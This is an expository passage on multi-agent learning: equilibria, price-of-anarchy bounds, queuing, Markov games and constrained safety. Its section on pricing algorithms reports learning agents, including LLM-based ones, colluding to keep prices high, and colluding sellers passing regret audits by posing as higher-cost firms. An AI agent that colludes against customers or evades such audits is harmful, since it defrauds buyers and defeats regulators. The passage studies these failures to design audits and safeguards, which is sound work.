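Learning agents can nevertheless get from near (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), because they all change their strategies at once. If each chooses 1 with the same probability w, then w changes at the rate w(1 − w)(2w − 1)², which is never negative. If w starts just above 0, it rises toward 1/2, and any small disturbance that moves it above 1/2 lets it rise to 1. In the full game, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) belong to different sink equilibria, but any attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must also contain (1, 1, 1). Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a more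 complicated counterexample with two agents.

Learning can leave a closed set even when the game has no other closed set except the set of all joint actions. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a game in which agent 1 chooses Front or Back, agent 2 Left or Right, and agent 3 Top or Bottom. Seven of the eight joint actions form a closed set, and no agent gains by moving to the eighth, (Back, Left, Bottom).

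Suppose agent 3 almost always plays Top, while the other two each choose between their actions with equal probability. Agent 3's average payoff is 1/2 from Top and 5/2 from Bottom, because Bottom yields 10 when the others play (Front, Left), which they do a quarter of the time. Agent 3 therefore moves towards Bottom. But the others also play (Back, Left) a quarter of the time, so the excluded joint action, (Back, Left, Bottom), occurs more often. However close to the closed set's region the agents start, some paths take them a fixed distance away from it. If the excluded joint action were a collision, a safety argument based only on preferences would not account for it.

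Abbadi and colleagues repair the method by taking the payoffs into account again. For each pair of joint actions, one inside the set and one outside, they add up how much each agent would gain by switching alone to its part of the outside action. If every total is negative, the set's region is an attractor for a broad class of these learning rules. Under the replicator dynamic, the probability of a joint action grows at a rate equal to the average of these totals under the agents' current strategies, so near the region every outside action becomes less likely.

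At the crossing, the set that contains only (Go, Yield) passes because its totals are all negative. The total towards (Yield, Go) is −3, made up of −1 for A and −2 for B, and the totals towards (Go, Go) and (Yield, Yield) are −2 and −1. In the three-agent game, agent 1 would lose 1 and agent 3 would gain 10 in the move from (Front, Left, Top) towards (Back, Left, Bottom). The total is 9, so the set fails.

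The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For two agents, Biggar and Papadimitriou use the same total but need it only for pairs of joint actions in two-by-two blocks of the payoff table that have three corners inside the sink equilibrium and one outside. A computer can check either condition in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million joint actions.

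### Stable cycles, and what to predict

In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) proved that if a sink equilibrium is a single cycle of joint actions, the cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. In Shapley's game without ties, if play starts near the cycle, the probability of the other three joint actions therefore tends to zero. If those three were collisions, they would become ever rarer, even though the agents never settle on fixed strategies.

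The paper also provides a stability test for cycles that some arrows leave. To count as stable, a cycle only has to attract play from some range of starting points. The test uses a dynamic in which every agent plays its best reply to the others' past behaviour. Each action's total score then changes at a constant rate until some agent switches, so a matrix converts the scores at the start of a lap into those at the end. The cycle is stable if one eigenvalue of this matrix is real, greater than 1 and larger in size than all the others, and if play that starts from its eigenvector follows the cycle. In Shapley's game this eigenvalue is about 10, because each of the six stages lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. A cycle is stable under this dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

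Biggar and Papadimitriou argue in both papers that attractors, rather than Nash equilibria, are the right prediction of what learning agents will do. Learning often fails to reach a Nash equilibrium, and no efficient method is known for computing one in general. Sink equilibria exist in every game, and a computer can find them from the payoff table in almost linear time. The 2026 paper cites a three-agent game in which the total payoff on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the Nash equilibrium. It also cites experiments with people in which the average over a cycle predicted behaviour better than the equilibrium did.

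However, an attractor can be the whole space of profiles, in which case it rules out nothing. Abbadi and colleagues give four games with the same preference graph and no attractor smaller than the whole space, in which learning ends up in different places. The argument also applies only to agents that learn by gradual adjustment, not to agents that anticipate one another's reactions.

At the crossing, one of the three Nash equilibria is mixed and allows crashes. The other two are crash-free, and only those two are the smallest attractors.

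## Bounds on total cost, and harm to outsiders

We can sometimes prove that the agents' total cost will stay close to the lowest possible, even when we can't predict how they will end up behaving. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any joint choice could achieve. A value of 1 means that every Nash equilibrium achieves this lowest total cost.

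The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads to the same town. The wide road always takes 1 minute, while the narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so if everyone uses it, nobody gains by switching. The total delay is then 1,000 minutes. The lowest possible total is 500 × 1 + 500 × 1/2 = 750 minutes, when 500 drivers take each road. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,000/750 = 4/3.

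No road network has a higher ratio if delays grow linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it. The ratio can be much higher if delays grow faster than linearly. If the narrow road took (x/1000)^10 minutes, all the drivers would still use it, but the best split would take about 285 minutes in total, so the ratio would be 3.5.

A new road can make the equilibrium worse, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes, each with one stretch that takes 45 minutes and another that takes one minute per 100 cars. They split evenly, and each trip takes 65 minutes. If the city then opens an instant link that lets drivers combine the two stretches that slow with traffic, everyone takes that route, and each trip takes 80 minutes. The best plan with the link would average 64.7 minutes, so the ratio is 1.24, within the limit of 4/3.

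### From equilibria to learners

These ratios describe equilibria, which learning agents may never reach. Tim Roughgarden found a condition, called smoothness, under which the same kind of bound also covers no-regret learners. Write Cᵢ(s) for agent i's cost under the joint choice s, and C(s) for the total. A game is smooth, with constants λ and μ < 1, if for every two joint choices s and s*,

Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

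On the left, each agent in turn switches alone to its part of s* while the others keep to s.

Suppose that n agents each have regret of at most ε, and let s* be the cheapest joint choice. The proof has three steps:

1. Each agent's average cost is at most ε more than it would have paid by always choosing its part of s*.
2. Adding this up over the agents, the average total cost is at most the average of Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ), plus nε.
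3. By smoothness, the average total cost is therefore at most λC(s*) + μ × (average total cost) + nε.

Rearranging gives

average total cost ≤ (λC(s*) + nε) / (1 − μ).

As regret vanishes, the upper bound on total cost approaches λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible cost. The bound holds even if the agents do not know s* and their play never converges.

The condition holds in congestion games with linear delays. In a congestion game, each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. Suppose a road takes ax + b minutes with x users, and that x agents use it under s and y under s*. An agent that switches to this road alone finds at most x + 1 users there, including itself. The y agents would therefore pay at most y(a(x + 1) + b) between them. For whole numbers,

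y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

When y = 1, this reduces to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which fails only when x is strictly between 1 and 2. When y is 2 or more, the original inequality holds for every x. Summing over all roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the average total cost for no-regret learners is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible cost. Some games with linear delays reach this ratio exactly.

If each driver adds a negligible amount of traffic, x + 1 becomes x. The inequality yx ≤ y² + x²/4 then gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and the limit falls to 4/3.

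The general bound can be loose for a particular game. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two cars and two identical roads, where each road's delay equals the number of cars on it. The best plan puts one car on each road, so each car has a delay of 1. At the worst equilibrium, both drivers choose by tossing a coin, and each has an expected delay of 3/2. With N cars, the ratio of these two delays is 1 + 1/N, which approaches 1 as N grows, while the general bound stays at 5/2.

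### Queues that carry over

The smoothness proof treats each round as a fresh copy of the same game. This is reasonable for a daily commute, since Monday's traffic jam clears before Tuesday morning. But when a busy server turns away a packet of data, the sender has to send it again, so one bad round makes the next one worse. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, analysed a model of this problem in which several senders share several servers. Four things happen in every step:

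1. Each sender receives a new packet with a fixed probability, its arrival rate.
2. Each sender with packets waiting sends its oldest one to a server of its choice.
3. Each server picks the oldest packet it has received and processes it with a fixed probability, its service rate.
4. The servers return all unprocessed packets, and each sender learns only whether its own packet got through.

The system is stable if the expected number of waiting packets never exceeds some fixed limit. Apart from borderline cases, a central scheduler can keep the system stable exactly when, for every k, the k fastest servers have a higher total rate than the k busiest senders. Gaitonde and Tardos proved that independent no-regret learners also keep the system stable if a central scheduler could keep it stable at twice the arrival rates.

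The proof considers a long stretch of steps and the senders that still have old packets at the end. Each fast server either processed many old packets or was often free of them. In the second case, a sender with old packets would have had priority at that server, so its low regret implies that it got about as many packets through elsewhere as it would have there. Together, the two cases imply that old packets receive at least about half of the relevant capacity, which is enough to make long queues shrink on average if capacity is more than double the arrivals.

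The factor of 2 cannot be improved for no-regret learners in general. Suppose ten senders each have an arrival rate of 0.11, and one server has a rate of 1 while nine have a rate of 0.09. If all the senders always use the fast server, each gets a packet through in 10% of steps. With a slow server, a sender would have got a packet through in only 9% of steps, so no sender has regret. But 1.1 packets arrive per step on average and only one leaves, so about 1,000 packets are waiting after 10,000 steps. The servers' total capacity is 1.81, or 1.65 times the total arrival rate. With more senders, similar examples bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 2.

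The rule that servers take the oldest packet first is essential. If they picked at random among the packets received, the spare capacity needed would grow at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of senders. Many senders with little traffic could then crowd the fast servers and leave a busy sender with too little service. Under the oldest-first rule, a sender whose packets have waited longest gains priority, which drives the others towards slower servers.

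The theorem also requires low regret with high probability over stretches of a particular length. Standard algorithms need that length as an input, so the senders must coordinate their settings to some extent.

Another example shows why regret is a poor guide when earlier steps affect later ones. Two senders each have an arrival rate of 0.51, and the servers have rates of 1 and 0.49. If both senders always use the fast server, each succeeds in half of all steps. The slow server would give a success rate of only 0.49, so neither sender has regret. Yet 1.02 packets arrive per step and only one leaves, so the queues grow without limit. If one sender used the slow server in 5% of steps, the two servers would together clear up to 1.0245 packets per step, and both queues would stay bounded. That sender would have regret by the usual formula, which compares its choices with the fast server's performance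 in the same steps and leaves out the priority that the sender's older packets gain later.

*Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) therefore considers patient senders, each of which picks fixed probabilities for using the servers to minimise the long-run growth of its own backlog, given what the others do. At every Nash equilibrium, the system is stable if a central scheduler could keep it stable with all the servers running e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times more slowly.

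This factor is also the best possible. If n equal senders choose at random among n equal servers, the share of servers that receive a packet in a given step approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. The proof gradually transforms an equilibrium into a simpler profile that clears packets no faster, then bounds that profile. It does not use smoothness. Unlike the factor of 2, the factor of 1.58 applies only to equilibria, and the paper does not prove that any learning rule reaches one.

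### When regret does not vanish

The main objection to these bounds on learners' costs is that they need regret to become small, and in a large system this may take too long or never happen. Chotibut and colleagues show how badly things can go in a game whose price of anarchy is 1. Drivers choose between two roads, and each road's delay is proportional to its traffic. Every driver is negligible, and all of them use exponential weights with the same fixed learning rate. If a share x takes the first road today, the share tomorrow is

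x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))).

Here b is the first road's share at equilibrium, and a grows with both the learning rate and the number of drivers. If too many drivers use the first road today, some move to the other road tomorrow. When a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), so many move that the correction overshoots, and the split no longer settles at the equilibrium.

Suppose the roads are identical and each takes one minute per 100 drivers on it. The drivers multiply a road's weight by 0.9 for every minute of delay. The threshold is then about 3,800 drivers. From almost any starting split, the formula gives the following results.

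| Drivers | Long-run split | Delay at equilibrium | Average delay while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50% on each road | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5,000 | 12% and 88%, swapping daily | 25 minutes | 39.6 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.5% and 99.5%, swapping daily | 50 minutes | 98.9 minutes |

With 10,000 drivers, almost everyone takes the same road each day, and the average delay is nearly double the optimum. Counting cars over a month would not reveal the problem, because each road carries half of the traffic on average. This does not contradict the smoothness theorem, because the theorem's assumption fails here. With 5,000 drivers, anyone who had stuck to one road would have averaged 25 minutes, so each driver's regret stays at 14.6 minutes per day.

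If the roads differ enough that the equilibrium split is not 50–50, high enough demand makes the traffic chaotic. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of drivers take one road at equilibrium. As demand rises, the split first alternates between two values, then repeats every four days, and finally becomes chaotic. The average split still equals the equilibrium split.

A smaller learning rate can prevent the overshooting. In the version of exponential weights described earlier, each learner divides its payoffs by the highest possible payoff. If drivers choosing between two identical roads likewise divided every delay by the longest possible one, their choices would settle unless the learning rate were extremely high.

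However, the regret bound grows in proportion to the longest delay, which is 100 minutes with 10,000 drivers. The bound falls below one minute only after about 28,000 days, or 76 years. In this simple model, the drivers would settle much sooner than the bound guarantees. With the learning rate suited to 28,000 days, a small imbalance between the roads would halve about every nine months, which is still slow for a city whose traffic changes every year.

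Chotibut and colleagues add that shrinking the learning rate over time does not help if demand keeps growing. The chaos can last forever if the rate falls as 1/√t while the number of drivers grows in proportion to √t. They also cite simulations of 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which exponential weights and Exp3 failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

### Costs that the total leaves out

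A bound on total cost covers only those whose costs are in the total. At the crossing, where the numbers are payoffs, the highest possible total divided by the lowest total at an equilibrium is 12/9, or 4/3. The two crash-free equilibria are the worst by this measure, because the mixed equilibrium has a slightly higher total despite its crashes. As with the regret limits, harm to a pedestrian would not change the result.

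In a market, a better result for the agents can be worse for everyone else. In the earlier market, where three sellers have a cost of 10, the cartel price of 20 earns them 120 per round and a competitive price of 11 earns them 12. If we count only profits, competition therefore achieves only a tenth of the optimum.

Adding the customers' gains to the total does not solve the problem. They buy at any price up to 20, so a higher price only moves money from them to the sellers. The combined gain is 120 per round at either price. To protect the customers, a guarantee has to limit the price or the behaviour that leads to it.

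### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs can learn to act like a cartel without being told to. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, sellers set prices by Q-learning, with the previous round as the state. Hartline recounts that the programs learned a pattern resembling tit-for-tat that kept prices above the competitive level. Nobody had written a collusive strategy into the programs, so inspecting their source code would not have revealed any intention to collude.

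A small example shows why a memory of one round is enough. Suppose two sellers share the twelve customers, and each charges 20 if both prices were the same in the last round and 10 if they differed. As long as both charge 20, each earns 60 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 earns 108 once, but then both charge 10 and earn nothing for a round before returning to 20. The cut gains the seller 48 now and loses it 60 in the next round, so the seller does not benefit if it values income in the next round at 80% or more of income now.

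Later experiments found similar behaviour under other conditions. Hartline lists studies in which sellers observed the market imperfectly or updated their prices at different times. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found it in pricing algorithms built on large language models, and the agents in Anthropic's pricing game colluded too.

Programs with no memory of earlier rounds can't learn to punish a price cut, but they can still end up with high prices by mistake. A Q-learner without states keeps one estimate for each price and updates only the one for the price it just charged. Suppose it sold nothing at a price of 19 while its rival charged 12. If the rival later moves to 20, a price of 19 would be very profitable, but the program still has the old estimate and may not try 19 again for a long time. In a study by Asker and colleagues, such learners reached competitive prices when they could see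 what every price would have earned, and higher prices when they saw only what the price they charged had earned.

### Auditing sellers for regret

Collusion law focuses on explicit agreements, which these programs do not make. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed auditing the sellers' behaviour instead. They call a seller competitive if its swap regret vanishes. Any seller can meet this standard on its own by using a suitable algorithm, and a regulator can check it from sales data without seeing the source code.

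The audit detects sellers that keep prices high through fear of retaliation. In the example with two sellers, each earns 60 per round at a price of 20. A seller that always charged 19 while the other stayed at 20 would have earned 108 per round, so each seller has a regret of 48 per round. The regret formula holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores the retaliation that would make the price cut unprofitable.

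The test does not depend on motive. A seller may have regret whether it openly commits to a high price so that its rivals will follow or sets a high price out of ignorance. A rival that replies with its own most profitable price passes the test.

If every seller passes with vanishing swap regret, the record of prices approaches the set of correlated equilibria of the one-round pricing game. This rules out prices that depend on threats about later rounds, but it does not guarantee prices close to cost. In Hartline's model, one buyer arrives per round, values the two sellers' products at separate random amounts between 0 and 1, and buys whichever offers the larger gain. Suppose each seller's cost is 0.1 and each can charge 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At equilibrium both charge 0.5, five times their cost, and each earns 0.15 per round. If they colluded, they would charge 0.6 and each earn 0.16.

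The regret of the colluding sellers is small. One that switched to 0.5 while the other stayed at 0.6 would earn 0.168, so the regret is only 0.008 per round. Small regrets take a great deal of data to detect. Let k be the number of possible prices, p the highest price, α the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price, r the target regret and δ the accepted chance of error. The audit passes sellers with regret up to r and fails those with regret above 2r after a number of rounds proportional to

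(kp / (αr))² × ln(k/δ).

In the example, a target of 0.004 would separate competitive sellers from colluding ones if each seller tried every price in at least 0.5% of rounds. With a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 1.3 trillion rounds, up to a constant factor. Halving either α or r quadruples this number. The theorem shows only that this many rounds are enough, so a less conservative test might need far fewer. Further work in 2025 removed the need for a known list of prices and a minimum rate of exploration.

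The regulator may also not know the sellers' costs. As with the advertiser's private value, the audit then uses whichever cost gives the seller the lowest regret. In the example, a price of 0.6 produces no regret if the cost is between 0.18 and 0.36. Two colluding sellers with a true cost of 0.1 would therefore pass the audit. Hartline reports that the 2025 work found the same failure in a simulation of Q-learners, whose prices looked like those of competing sellers with higher costs.

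Agents can also harm an outsider when everyone knows the payoffs and nobody has regret. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) studied no-regret agents whose users let them pay one another during the game. They show that in auctions, making no payments is not an equilibrium, because at least one user gains by introducing them. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the bidders can keep almost all of the item's value, while the auctioneer's revenue tends to zero. In first-price auctions with two bidders, revenue is low but remains positive.

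Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.8. If both bid their values in a second-price auction, the first bidder wins and pays 0.8. The second bidder loses with any bid below 1, so it is indifferent among those bids. If the first bidder pays the second 0.01 for each round in which the second bids 0, the second learns to bid 0, and the auctioneer receives nothing. Both bidders would pass an audit for swap regret even if the regulator ignored the payments, because the first already gets the item for free and the second could win only by paying 1 for something it values at 0.8.

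## Games with changing states and shared constraints

In a Markov game, as in the queues, an action also changes the state that every agent faces next, so its immediate payoff can be a poor measure of its worth.

Suppose a crossing is either clear or jammed. When it is clear, car A earns 5 by entering and 4 by waiting. Entering jams the crossing for the next round, and A then earns nothing whatever it does. If A always enters, it averages 2.5 per round, but it would average 4 by always waiting. The usual regret formula does not count this loss because it holds the state of each round fixed. In the rounds A played, waiting would have earned 4 instead of 5 when the crossing was clear and nothing when it was jammed, so A has no regret under the formula.

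### Regret against whole policies

Regret in a Markov game therefore has to compare whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation that can arise. Foster and colleagues divide play into episodes with a fixed number of steps. Write V(π, t) for the total reward an agent would expect in episode t from policy π if the others kept the policies they used in that episode, and π(t) for the policy the agent actually used. Its regret per episode is

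Regret(n) = (1/n) × [ max over π of Σ V(π, t) − Σ V(π(t), t) ].

The result depends on which policies the maximum includes. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy can also use what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose each episode consists of ten rounds of the crossing game, and car B goes throughout every odd episode and yields throughout every even one. A's best Markov policy is to always yield, which earns 40 per episode on average. With a history-dependent policy, A can yield in the first round, infer B's move from its own payoff and play the best reply in the other nine rounds, which earns 44.5 on average. If A always yields, it has no regret against Markov policies but a regret of 4.5 per episode against history-dependent ones.

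In principle, an agent could treat each policy as a single action and run exponential weights over all of them. With ten states, 20 steps and two actions, there are 2^200 deterministic Markov policies. The regret bound depends on this number only through its natural logarithm, which is about 139, but no computer could store that many weights.

### Why independent learning can be intractable

Foster and colleagues asked whether a more efficient algorithm could give every agent vanishing regret if all the agents ran it independently. This is easier than coping with arbitrary opponents, but they proved that no such algorithm works in every game:

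- With two agents that play Markov policies, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless one exists for finding Nash equilibria, and hence for every problem in PPAD.
- With three agents that may play history-dependent policies, none exists unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomised algorithm.
- With m agents in an unknown game, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with m, however much computing power it has. This result needs no unproven assumption.

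All three results hold even if a central computer chooses everyone's policies, provided that the agents draw their actions independently.

The proof for two agents builds a Markov game that repeats a one-round game many times in each episode. Suppose the agents had low regret over T episodes. One agent could deviate by watching the other's first moves, working out which of the T recorded policies they fit, and then making the best reply, much as car A could above. Identifying the policy takes a number of moves that grows only with ln T. If even this deviation would gain little, the agents must already have been close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game at some step. A computer could then extract that equilibrium from the record, although finding one is PPAD-hard.

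Computing an equilibrium centrally can also be hard. In a one-round game, linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that the same task is PPAD-hard in Markov games if the joint policy must be stationary, meaning that it uses the same probabilities whenever a state recurs. The task is hard even with two agents that take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. This result assumes that no agent may gain more than the margin by deviating, whatever the starting state. If that limit only has to hold on average over the starting states, the hardness result for a fixed margin depends on a further conjecture.

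Their construction lets only one agent act in each state, so correlation between the agents has no effect and every coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete without this restriction, when both agents affect the rewards but only one controls how the state changes. Yet no-regret learning is efficient in those games, because the controlling agent alone determines how often each state occurs. The learning yields an equilibrium in which the agents share a random number at the start and use it to choose their policies.

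The difficulty also disappears for a known game if the joint policy may depend on the step number. A computer can start at the last step, where each state is an ordinary one-round game, and find a coarse correlated equilibrium for each state. It then uses the equilibrium payoffs as the values of those states when solving the step before, and so on back to the start. A stationary policy has no last step to start from, and the value of each state depends on the policy the computer is trying to find.

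### What agents can still learn

V-learning avoids the hardness results because its guarantee covers only the final joint policy. Each agent runs a separate no-regret learner for every state and step. Afterwards, the agents use shared random numbers to pick moments from the learning history and play the strategies they had then. As Garrido-Merchán notes, the number of samples grows with the largest number of actions any single agent has, not with the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but the number of samples grows only with the five.

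The shared random numbers matter for safety. Suppose that in half of the learning history car A went and B yielded, and in the other half B went and A yielded. If the cars use the shared numbers to pick the same moment from that history and repeat what they did then, they never crash, whereas if each picks a moment separately, both go a quarter of the time and crash.

Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm, SPoCMAR, whose final policy depends only on the state and the step number, but its agents need shared random bits while they learn as well. The table shows how the difficulty of finding a coarse correlated equilibrium depends on what the joint policy may use.

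| The joint policy may use | Known game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| The state | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| The state and step number | Efficient, working back from the last step | Efficient with SPoCMAR |
| The whole history | Efficient | Efficient with V-learning |

The agents in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) need no shared random bits, but they learn much more slowly. If all the agents run the algorithm for T episodes of H steps, their average play comes within an amount proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)) of a coarse correlated equilibrium, even when deviations may use history. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes if H = 1, and about 1,300 times as many if H = 10. With discounting, distant steps count for little, so the time needed grows more slowly than an exponential, though still faster than any polynomial.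 Under a stronger assumption about PPAD, Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that independent learners cannot in general reach high accuracy in polynomial time.

Reaching an equilibrium may not be enough, since some equilibria are much worse than others. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), agents choose among equilibria by exchanging one bit each per round. They try deterministic policies at random. After each trial, an agent signals that it is discontent if it could have gained more than a set tolerance by changing its own policy. Otherwise it signals that it is content with a probability that rises with its payoff. The agents then adopt the joint policy for which they most often all signaled content at once.

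In the one-round crossing game, only the two crash-free equilibria can pass this test if the tolerance is zero. If each car tolerates a loss of 1, (Yield, Yield) also passes, and the cars will favour it because its total payoff is 12 instead of 9. Neither car gets across in that outcome, so a designer has to choose both the tolerance and the welfare measure carefully. While the cars are still exploring, they crash in a quarter of the trials.

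Under mild conditions, the agents' total welfare loss relative to the best tolerated equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time. This is consistent with the hardness results because the agents have to sample the whole set of joint policies, which contains about a million for two cars with ten states and two actions each.

### When the simulator is slightly wrong

Agents often learn in a simulator that differs from the world they later act in. Small differences can matter because two nearly identical games can have very different equilibria. In *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) therefore has each agent judge a joint policy by its worst-case return over all transition probabilities within a distance ρ of the simulator's. If braking cars skid in 1% of simulated cases and ρ = 0.05, they can skid in 6%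 of cases in the worst case.

The algorithm finds a joint policy under which no agent can improve its own worst case by more than ε if it ignores its recommendations. The number of samples again grows with the largest number of actions any one agent has, whereas the earlier bound for this model grew with the number of joint actions. But the new bound grows faster with the number of steps and the required accuracy. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only for nine or more agents when there are ten steps, rewards are at most 1 per step, ρ = 0.1, ε = 1 and each agent has five actions.

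The method needs a simulator that can start from any state with any joint action. It also protects the agents' returns but not their safety, so making an equilibrium robust does not remove any crashes it allows.

### Markov potential games

Stronger results hold in Markov potential games, which extend potential games to changing states. When one agent changes its policy, the potential Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected return. This class includes games in which all agents share one reward.

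Independent policy gradient works here. Each agent updates its policy by gradient ascent on its own expected return. When one agent changes its policy, its return and Φ change by the same amount, so the agents' simultaneous updates together form a gradient ascent step on Φ. If the steps are small enough, Φ keeps rising until no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone.

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that the agents reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² if they know the exact gradients. If they must estimate the gradients from experience, the best cited bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε^4.5, so halving ε increases the bound by a factor of about 23.

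However, the class is narrow. Kiremitci and colleagues point out that extending potential games to changing states requires strong assumptions about their structure, and that maximising the potential does not necessarily maximise welfare.

### Safety as a shared limit

A designer can state safety as a separate constraint instead of changing the rewards. A constrained Markov game adds a cost function, which might assign 1 to each collision, and a limit on the expected total cost per episode. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses this formulation for cooperative agents that share one cost and one limit per episode.

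The corresponding solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium. This is a joint policy that satisfies the shared constraint and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, if the new joint policy must also satisfy the constraint. The policies each agent may choose therefore depend on the other agents' policies.

At the crossing, car A goes with probability p and car B with probability q, and pq must be at most 0.01. A may go up to 20% of the time if B goes 5% of the time, but only 2% if B goes half the time. The constraint excludes the mixed Nash equilibrium, where pq = 1/9, but it also creates new equilibria. At p = q = 0.1, each car would earn more by going more often, but doing so would break the constraint, so this pair is an equilibrium. So is every other pair with pq = 0.01 and both probabilities below 1/3.

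These equilibria can be very unequal because the constraint limits the total risk but not each car's share of it. Both cars earn 5.67 per round at p = q = 0.1, but near p = 1/3 and q = 0.03, A earns about 6.18 and B about 4.67.

### Steps that are safe alone but not together

Now suppose p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, so that pq = 0.005. Each car can correctly calculate that doubling its own probability would raise pq only to the limit of 0.01. If both double their probabilities at once, pq becomes 0.02, twice the limit.

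Giving each car its own fixed limit would solve this. If neither may go more than 10% of the time, pq cannot exceed 0.01. But this rule also forbids both crash-free equilibria, in which one car always goes.

A more flexible remedy is for agents to take turns updating. In Alatur and colleagues' method, each agent computes its best permitted reply to the others' current policies, and only the agent with the most to gain updates. At the crossing, A would gain 0.085 per round by raising p to 0.2, and B would gain 0.035 by raising q to 0.1. So A updates first and uses up the remaining allowed risk, which leaves B at 5%.

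Every update moves the agents from one permitted joint policy to another and raises the updating agent's return, and hence the potential, by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the potential can rise by at most nH, so the agents reach an ε-approximate generalised equilibrium after at most 2nH/ε updates. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 240 updates.

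The agents must start from a permitted joint policy. At the crossing, both cars can start by yielding, but finding a permitted policy may be hard in general. The method also requires the other agents to keep their policies fixed while one agent learns.

Agents can update at the same time if they leave a safety margin. From p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, both cars could safely multiply their probabilities by √2, which brings pq to exactly 0.01. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, build a margin into a general learning rule. The rule keeps the expected cost a fixed amount below the limit and counts the size of each joint policy change as an extra cost, so a large change must leave more room below the limit.

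Each agent approximates this update through a series of smaller steps. When the measured cost is low enough, the agent moves towards higher reward, and otherwise it moves towards lower cost. All the agents observe the same cost, so they can tell without communicating when to reduce it.

Jordan and colleagues prove that at least one joint policy produced during learning is an ε-approximate generalised equilibrium, but the theorem does not identify which one. The number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ with exact gradients. With estimated gradients, the guarantee holds only in expectation, and halving ε takes about 128 times as many samples. The theorem assumes that all agents share the same cost and use the same algorithm, and that the starting policy keeps this cost strictly below the limit. In a simulation of up to eight factories under a pollution tax, the agents met a minimum production requirement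 only approximately.

### Why penalty prices can fail

Penalties seem to require less coordination. Each agent's reward is reduced by λ for each unit of cost, and the designer raises λ if the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. With λ fixed, a constrained Markov potential game becomes an unconstrained one, so independent policy gradient applies. With a single agent, the method is supported by strong duality, which means that the best value calculated with penalties equals the best value the constraint permits.

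Alatur and colleagues show that strong duality can fail with two agents. In their single-state example, the agents share the rewards below. They incur a cost of 1 when both go fast, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2.

| | Agent 2 slow | Agent 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 slow | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 fast | 2 | 4 |

If λ is below 1, the agents do best when both go fast, which costs twice the limit. If λ is above 1, they do best when both go slowly and earn 3. At λ = 1, the two are equally good. The best permitted policy is for each agent to go fast about 71% of the time, which earns 3.09, but no value of λ makes this policy the agents' best choice.

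The calculation with prices gives a value of 3.5 instead. The agents could earn this by tossing a shared coin, both going fast on heads and slowly on tails, but not by randomising separately. If the designer kept adjusting the price and the agents always found their best joint reply, the agents would alternate between both going fast and both going slowly. Their average cost could meet the limit even though they broke it half the time.

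In a test on a 4 × 4 grid, Alatur and colleagues limited expected collisions between two agents to 0.1 per episode. Turn-taking led to a collision probability of 0.1, while one solution to the version of the problem with penalties for collisions had a collision in every episode.

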